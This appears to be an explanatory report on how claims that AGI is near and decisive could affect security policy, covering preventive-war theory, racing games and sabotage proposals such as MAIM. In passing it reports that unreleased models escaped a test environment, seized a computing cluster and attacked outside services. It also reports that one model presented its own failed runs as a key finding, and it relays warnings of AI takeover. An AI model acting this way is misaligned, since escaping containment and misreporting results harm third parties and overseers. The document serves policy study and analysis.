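# How Claims of Imminent AGI Affect National Security Threat Perception

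## Claims that AGI is near and decisive, and how they could reach security policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. The heads of the leading American AI companies, and some forecasters and policy analysts, say that AGI is at most a few years away. Many of them add that the first country to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage over its rivals. If the officials who plan for war, espionage and trade restrictions believe this, they may see a rival's AI programme as far more dangerous than before, and measures they once thought reckless may start to seem prudent. Most of the evidence on whether officials react this way comes from the United States.

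### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the common definition of AGI as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a research programme at the RAND Corporation, extends the term to "human-level or superhuman-level" cognition. That includes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. People therefore use "AGI" both for a machine that does the work of a good analyst and for one that outthinks every analyst alive, though the two would have very different effects on a war.

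People use "AGI" to mean different things, which causes confusion. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg", evidently the company's president Greg Brockman, was saying AGI had arrived. Prominent forecasters still thought that AI able to replace a laboratory's researchers was yet to come. An official who hears that AGI is here, and sees the same balance of ships and missiles as last year, could reasonably conclude that AGI does not matter much, while one who takes AGI to mean superintelligence will think there is an emergency.

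Threat perception is an official's judgment of how much harm a rival could do, how likely that harm is and how soon it could come. A state that perceives a serious threat can take preventive action, using sabotage or force to stop a rival from becoming stronger, or preemptive action, using force against an attack it believes is about to happen. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. International lawyers generally allow states more room for preemption, because the threatened state has little time to try anything else.

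The word "imminent" is ambiguous here. A rival may be close to finishing AGI without being close to attacking anyone, and a strike on its data centres would then be preventive rather than preemptive, however short the timeline. But someone who believes that the first state with AGI wins everything may come to see finishing the system as the attack itself.

### Imminence and decisiveness

The imminence claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years or sooner, which forecasters call a short timeline. The decisiveness claim is that the first state to have AGI will gain a large and lasting advantage over its rivals. People often conflate the two, but they affect different parts of threat perception. Imminence affects how soon the harm could come, and decisiveness affects how bad it would be. Officials have less reason to treat AGI as an urgent security threat if they expect it soon but think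 it will change little, or if they think it will be decisive but is forty years away.

The CNAS report assumes, but does not forecast, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and denies that building it would automatically bring dominance. A state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, task by task, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this would sometimes prove unworkable. The report lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power. Enthusiasts would expect three of them: economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities. The other two are loss of control over the AI and political effects further downstream, either of which could leave the winner of the race weaker than before.

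The standard example of a claim that AGI would be decisive, but not necessarily near, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world, but he said he was unsure how many decades away that was. Mitre and Predd take a similar but milder position. They expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries, and want Washington to prepare, but they do not commit themselves on when or whether AGI will arrive.

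People who believe AGI is both near and decisive usually connect the two claims through an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough to do AI research, the research yields better AI, and progress keeps accelerating. In that case, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap before the second country caught up. Without the explosion, the second country reaches AGI a few months later and the first country's advantage is brief.

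Much therefore depends on a technical question about feedback, which short timelines do not settle. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might accelerate its own development, responds to new evidence that came out in November 2026. He now considers early automation of AI research much more likely, but an explosion only moderately more likely, and calls it "far from inevitable". In the feedback loop he describes, better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the step from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the step from labour to effort, because research also needs experiments, and a shortage of computing power to run them could still slow everything down.

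### Who makes the claims

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has claimed in increasingly urgent essays that AGI is near. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI had started to help build its successors. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

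Amodei says less about whether AGI would be decisive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts, more than he demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count, a question that anyone who claims AGI would be decisive should answer.

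Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research and development will be fully automated by 2028, according to an August 2026 evidence review by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious, estimating in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Even that is a short time for defence ministries, since a new class of warship can take longer to develop.

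These people have changed what they want done about it. IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of the most advanced AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development through international coordination. In September, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined Amodei's call, and IFP counts Altman and Hassabis among those open to managing the pace. Company heads have commercial reasons to talk up both their products and the Chinese competition. Those reasons fit a call to slow down less well than a call to race, but they still apply.

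Outside the companies, the two fullest statements of these claims came from former OpenAI employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In his account, automated researchers would then compress years of progress into perhaps one, producing superintelligence. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and cited the 1991 Gulf War as a case in which a technological lead of a couple of decades produced a rout. He expected the US government to eventually run the effort itself, and he urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies.

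*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors in April 2025, tells a similar story. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's model early in 2027, and American officials consider attacks on Chinese data centres. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) summarise its core technical claim as a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

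Both documents are now old enough to check, and the *AI 2027* authors have kept score in public. Their dates have moved in both directions:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would fall somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.
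- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found their dates only slightly shorter.
- In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

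The November jump came mostly from one report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. They converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. Forecasters should revise their forecasts after a result like that, but it also suggests that the model was missing something, and an official may reasonably wonder whether it has other gaps.

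METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. A good deal of the shift in expert opinion therefore rests on material that most officials cannot inspect. The shift was still broad. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions that includes a section on the many sceptics, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

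### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now write and run software with little supervision and solve mathematics problems that experts designed to be too hard for them. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% at launch on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of such problems. IFP cites research in which models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A security official may well give that incident more weight than any test score.

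Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's internal record of a simpler measure, log-perplexity, for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each word-fragment that actually comes next, so lower is better.

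In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

That is a big change, but log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time through later stages of training. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The curve supports the view that progress has sped up, but it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

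The models' limits are clearest in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average but failed every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that again none of the six models tested, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the employee standard.

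AGI has not clearly arrived by this section's definition, because the weaknesses of current AI systems include judgment and open-ended work. But the claim that AGI is near is a serious forecast, supported by trends and test results that a sceptic has to answer. The claim that AGI would be decisive has no comparable support. No benchmark measures whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in national power, and being convinced that AGI is near does not give an official a reason to believe it would be decisive.

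### From claim to policy

A claim about AGI can influence a security decision in four steps. An official hears the claim, believes it to some degree, feels urgency as a result, and then prefers some options over others. The process can stop at any step.

Whether officials have heard these claims is the easiest step to establish, though they may have heard only part of the message, or a version that its originators would disown. Exposure also varies by country. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doubts that it guides the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. An American official who assumes that China is racing to build AGI may therefore be attributing Silicon Valley's goals to China.

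A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.5 that AGI will arrive within three years, and of 0.2 that it will be decisive if it does. The official's credence in a near and decisive AGI is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An official with that credence isn't predicting such an AGI, but the probability is still far too high to ignore given the claimed stakes. It may easily justify a larger budget for monitoring Chinese laboratories, though it is a much weaker justification for bombing them.

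An official can believe that AGI is near without feeling any urgency, because the official's own country is ahead or because nothing useful remains to be done. Officials can also feel urgency for other reasons. Many American officials worried about China long before anyone gave them a date for AGI. Someone who already wanted tighter controls on chip exports may quote an AGI forecast because it is convenient, in which case the forecast appears alongside the policy without having influenced it.

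The options themselves run from mild to extreme:

1. Spending. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced AI.
2. Deregulation, such as lighter rules for AI developers or quicker permits for data centres and power plants.
3. Export controls on advanced chips and on the machines that make them, which IFP would tighten to extend the American lead and buy time.
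4. Negotiation. IFP would use the existing US-China dialogue on AI to draft joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress.
5. Espionage. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.
6. Sabotage of a rival's AI projects, the threat at the centre of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states use it to deter each other from seeking AI dominance.
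7. Military strikes on data centres or other facilities.

Urgency can support any of these, and people with similar timelines have drawn very different conclusions from them. Aschenbrenner, expecting AGI around 2027, wanted a government-led effort to win the race to build it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, in part because they think China could probably steal the method. Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it, keep the export controls and talk to Beijing. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China and, in the same list, rehearsing when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI.

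A short timeline rules out measures that take years, such as negotiating a treaty with inspectors or building a domestic chip industry. An official who expects AGI next year will look for measures that work within months, such as cutting off chip sales, stealing a model or wrecking a data centre. A short timeline also favours a quick mutual halt, although the halt may not hold for long if neither side can verify it.

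## What theories of preventive war predict

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why a state might attack a rival that has not attacked it. They devised it with armies, territory and nuclear programmes in mind, but it applies to AGI with little adjustment and shows which beliefs about AGI would affect a decision about war.

### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so it is puzzling that states fight instead of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would ever miss such a bargain.

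He found two answers convincing. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to bluff. The second is that governments face commitment problems. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one will have an incentive to break it later, and no authority above them can enforce it.

Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to demand no more in ten years than it does now, but its rival knows that it will be able to get more by then. Even conceding everything in dispute today may not satisfy a rival that fears later demands. On this account, growing power alone does not cause war, because both sides would choose peace if the rising state could bind itself to its promise.

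Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies both preemptive attacks by states that gain from striking first and conflicts over sources of future power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. A lead in AI research would be such a source if it grew with time, as believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

As Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War*, the standard models also predict that the likely attacker is the declining state, and that rising states will keep the peace because peace lets them go on rising. Monteiro and Debs think this leaves some important wars unexplained, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that fought anyway.

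AGI could make the commitment problem harder to solve than an ordinary arms build-up. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state usually backs such a promise with something it would lose by breaking it, such as its reputation. But the gains from overwhelming power might far exceed any penalty Washington could agree to today, and an aggressive government could behave well until it had that power. Intentions can also change once domination becomes possible, so rivals who trust the present government may still fear its successors.

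### A worked example

A simplified model shows where beliefs about AGI come in. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A declining state and its rival dispute a stake worth 1 today. The rival will concede all of it to keep the peace, but it cannot commit now to how it will act later. The declining state fears that its share of whatever they dispute in future will fall by D, and it assigns that fall a probability of q. If it gives the future a weight of W relative to today, its expected future loss from peace is W × q × D.

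If the state attacks, it has only a probability p of winning today's stake, which it could have had for certain, so it gives up 1 − p. War also costs c, measured in units of today's stake. Assume, generously to the attacker, that an attack always stops the rival's rise. Attacking then pays if

W × q × D > (1 − p) + c

With p = 0.7, D = 0.4, W = 4 and c = 0.5, the left side is 1.6 × q and the right side is 0.8, so attack pays only if q exceeds 0.5. If nuclear escalation is likely, c might be 2. The right side is then 2.3, while the left side cannot go above 1.6 even for a state that is certain of its decline, so attack never pays. Other changes to the starting case also move the threshold:

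| Case | p | D | W | c | Attack pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | q > 0.5 |
| Nuclear escalation likely | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | never |
| Rival would take everything | 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | q > 0.2 |
| Rival's advantage would be brief | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | never |
| War harder to win | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | q > 0.75 |

The claim that AGI would be decisive affects D, because a decisive technology would cause a larger loss of relative power for the country that falls behind. It also affects W, because a lasting advantage would harm that country for longer than a brief one. An official who thinks China or the United States would catch up within months of the other's breakthrough has little reason to start a war over it.

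Imminence also affects W. Suppose officials discount the future by 10% a year. A fall that begins in ten years then has about 35% of its full weight, so W drops from 4 to 1.4 and attacking is not worthwhile at any credence. If the fall begins in two years, W is 3.24 and attacking is worthwhile above a credence of about 0.62. When the threat is distant, a state also has less reason to attack now because it can wait, learn more and still attack later. Similarly, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a formal model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which the estimated time until a rival completes its weapons programme predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of the programme.

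The official imagined earlier, who doubted that AGI would be decisive, has a lower q of 0.1. In the starting case, this makes the left side 0.16, a fifth of the value needed for an attack. It would reach only 0.4 even if the official expected the rival to take everything.

This protection fails if the stakes grow without limit. An official who thinks national survival depends on the outcome might set W at 20 and D at 1, and a credence of 0.1 would then be enough to justify the war with losses of 0.5. Anyone who reasons this way should also assign enormous losses to a nuclear war, which threatens national survival at least as directly. But people under pressure do not always judge both dangers on the same scale, and losing the race may seem more vivid to them.

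### Doubt about AGI and doubt about the rival

Patell and Guest are hopeful that uncertainty could help prevent an attack. America's rivals may be unsure whether AI can give any state the power to dominate the others, whether the United States is on course to get that power, and whether it would use that power against them. If a rival assigns each a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, the probability of all three together is 0.125. Washington would not have to prove its good intentions conclusively, since modest reassurance might keep the combined probability below the level at which the rival would attack.

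Doubt about what a rival is doing can also make preventive war more likely. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If others would be able to see the programme, the threat of attack deters the government from starting it, and peace holds. If they wouldn't, the government may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it is finished. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that have no such programme. They illustrated the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

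AI programmes are partly visible. A large data centre is hard to hide, but satellite photographs can't show a better training method. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information than METR had at Anthropic. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian uses of AI look almost identical, so inspectors could verify an agreement only by examining systems that both governments want to keep secret. Their chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

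Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, in which states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks speed itself pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

Openness about capabilities has mixed effects in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which concerns accidents rather than attacks. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. If *k* is a state's performance after accounting for its precautions, its chance of winning is e^(m*k*₁) / (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂)). The parameter m measures how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.5 in *k* gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.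 Races with a high m are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut precautions, while states that learn they are close cut them to get ahead. When m is high enough, the second effect makes public knowledge of capabilities riskier than secrecy.

### When leaders would attack over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory to AGI directly. They released the study as a working paper in May 2025, and it later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They name four variables that determine how strong the pressure to attack would be:

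- The expected shift in the balance of power. In the worked example this covers D, W and q.
- The effectiveness of the available ways to stop it. The example simply assumes that an attack works. If it had only an even chance of stopping the rival's rise, the threshold in the starting case would go from 0.5 to 1, and attack would never pay.
- The cost of those methods, which is c.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Washington would not bomb a British laboratory on the verge of AGI, because it does not expect Britain to use AGI against it.

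Burdette and Demelash then worked through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to preventive military action. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The second finding fits the theory that declining states attack, because a monopolist whose rival is catching up is about to decline. The monopolist also has AGI to help it fight and has seen what AGI can do. Suppose a state that is behind has p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, while a monopolist has p = 0.9 and c = 0.3. With D and W as before, the state that is behind attacks only if its credence exceeds about 0.63, while the monopolist attacks if its credence exceeds 0.25. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes from whichever country develops AGI first. American companies are telling American officials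 that this will be the United States, yet American discussion often focuses on what a desperate China might do to American laboratories.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a gloomier conclusion from the same theory, applying Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and arguing that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The theory cannot settle this disagreement, because its prediction depends on how large and how certain the shift in power would look to the state that expects to weaken.

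Burdette and Demelash, quoted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 430*, argue that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. To start a war, leaders would probably need to believe that the shift in power was irreversible and would leave them at the mercy of enemies intent on destroying them, that force could stop it, and that the fighting would not escalate into an equally fatal general war. Few people who are confident of the first belief can be equally confident of the other two.

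Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for AI policy experts like himself. They can tell leaders how powerful the technology may become, which makes an attack more likely, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI somehow brings stability when it arrives. Clark grants that most people would naturally call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think this resolves the problem.

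Such briefings were already happening by March 2025. In written testimony reported that month by The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND raised the possibility that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so complete that the victim could not strike back. Mitre said "might", and he was describing problems that policymakers should prepare for, but a listener could easily remember the weapon and forget that it was only a possibility.

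Clark's dilemma is real but narrower than he suggests. Leaders become more inclined to attack if they believe that AGI will be decisive, but telling them everything experts know would not necessarily convince them of that. A full briefing would include the case against decisiveness, the ways a nuclear-armed rival could respond and the poor prospects of a clean strike. It might well leave an alarmed official calmer. The danger comes mainly from briefings that present the most dramatic possibility as the expected outcome.

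Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI infrastructure harder to destroy by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small set of buildings is worth attacking. This remedy does not depend on what leaders hear about AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a wider strategy based on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

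Hardening would be expensive. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, notes that defenders have to pay most of the cost in advance, and that an attacker can choose any weak point that remains. Private companies may refuse to give up efficiency for it. Hardening also takes time, and a rival may be tempted to strike before it loses the chance to do so successfully, which is a smaller version of the commitment problem.

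### Real and perceived advantages

In a chapter for the same volume, written thirty years after his article, Fearon considers whether AGI would produce the kind of power shift that is dangerous under his theory. He mostly thinks it would not, at least between states with nuclear weapons.

He argues that nuclear weapons let a small state deter a much larger one. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear power does not. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. If a huge economic and conventional military advantage doesn't let the United States overrun North Korea, an AGI-driven economic boom would not let it overrun China.

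To escape this, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy all the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. He counts thousands of uncertain steps. If just 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys or choose its moves at random, and no amount of intelligence could predict a coin toss made in private. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs into the other country or send them by undersea drone.

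Fearon complains that some discussions assume AGI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics. On that premise, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, and racing to build AGI would make no sense, because no government could safely hold such power. He concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, and that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly help a conventional attack for a while. He is more worried about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens than about AGI-armed conquerors.

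Fearon's case is strong against the claim that AGI would let one great power conquer another. It is weaker against the fear of slower losses, such as a rival's growing influence over trade, allies and disputed territory, though such losses are also less likely to drive a state to war. In the worked example's terms, he argues that D is small between nuclear powers and that c is very large.

That argument is about real advantages, but Mueller holds that the actual pace of AI progress matters less to stability than what leaders believe about it. Officials who think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack even if Fearon is right that the ability is a fantasy. Brundage likewise warns that a state in that position may feel it has to strike first. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Chinese researchers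 consistently treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. China could therefore feel threatened by an AI system that the US military does not control.

Mueller does not conclude that war is likely. A race ends in an attack only if leaders want to attack and deterrence fails, and deterrence usually works against large attacks because attackers can easily see what they would lose. He adds that Chinese leaders may not want to stop American AI. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would interfere with that plan. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Many forecasters now expect it sooner, but his argument about beliefs doesn't depend on the date.

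Deterrence is least reliable against small attacks that nobody can trace, such as a cyberattack or sabotage. In the worked example, a state that acts covertly does not risk its current stake, so the term 1 − p drops out. If the operation sets the state back 0.1 and has a 0.3 chance of averting the feared fall, it is worthwhile once 4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × q exceeds 0.1, which happens at a credence of about 0.21. Doubt about AGI therefore protects much better against war than against sabotage. Sabotage can still lead to war if the victim traces it, and a saboteur who is confident of staying hidden may underestimate that risk.

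Mueller advises Washington not to oversell the military potential of AGI while the United States leads and its rivals are nervous. He admits that the government's statements carry little weight compared with those of companies that want to attract investment.

### Racing and sabotage as games

Two RAND studies model the competition as a formal game. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same amount, here called R. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of reaching AGI first.

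A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and incurs R. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. If R is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. If R is 3, mutual restraint is stable, since neither country gains by breaking it alone. But mutual acceleration is stable too, so each still has to trust the other.

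Abraham and colleagues also extend the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each and smaller profits from AI along the way. In the simplest version, where each country picks one pace and sticks to it, a nearer AGI makes restraint harder to sustain if the prize outweighs the danger. With R at 1, the net temptation to accelerate is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds if it brings at least about 0.11 more in interim profit than racing. At a 50% chance, it has to bring at least 1 more. If the danger outweighs the prize, a nearer AGI makes restraint easier to sustain. This is consistent with the recent calls for a slowdown from forecasters and company heads who expect AGI very soon.

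These results depend on perceived advantage and perceived risk, which the model treats as the same for both countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may perceive them differently. A country that sees a huge advantage and little risk will race even if its rival sees the reverse. Neither country can attack the other in this game, so the game can explain why claims about AGI might speed up a race but not why they might lead to a strike.

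*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. They would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in the single-round game each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, except that in Root's game both countries carry out the sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

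The instability Root describes comes from the payoffs he assigns to AGI itself, including weapons that actually upset the balance. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, some of those payoffs are too high, and the sabotage they justify would be a mistake. Officials might still make that mistake if they believed the weapons would upset the balance.

In the worked example, the attacker goes to war at a credence of 0.6 and stays at peace at 0.4. Theories of preventive war cannot show which figure is closer to the view of a defence secretary or a Chinese general, whether such people think about AGI in these terms at all, or whose opinion would prevail if they disagreed. Burdette and Demelash can identify the beliefs that would make leaders more willing to attack, but determining how many leaders in Washington or Beijing hold those beliefs requires evidence about the leaders themselves.

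## Analysts' proposals for sabotage and strikes

In strategy papers, analysts who accept, if only for the sake of argument, that AGI is near or would be decisive recommend very different policies. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) described a debate ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption to stop anyone from building the technology. The commentary itself urged humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

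In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He wanted a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, with force as the last resort against anyone who broke it, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever built it. Later proposals are mostly about the fear that a rival will build such a system and keep control of it.

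### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) set out the best-known of these proposals, MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, at the time. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was already well known in Washington because he had chaired a commission on AI and national security that Congress set up.

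They argue first that states could lose their security because advanced AI could produce a "superweapon", and they distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those deterrents too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building an effective missile defence. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes and perfect shields apply to a strategic monopoly, but much less to subnuclear dominance.

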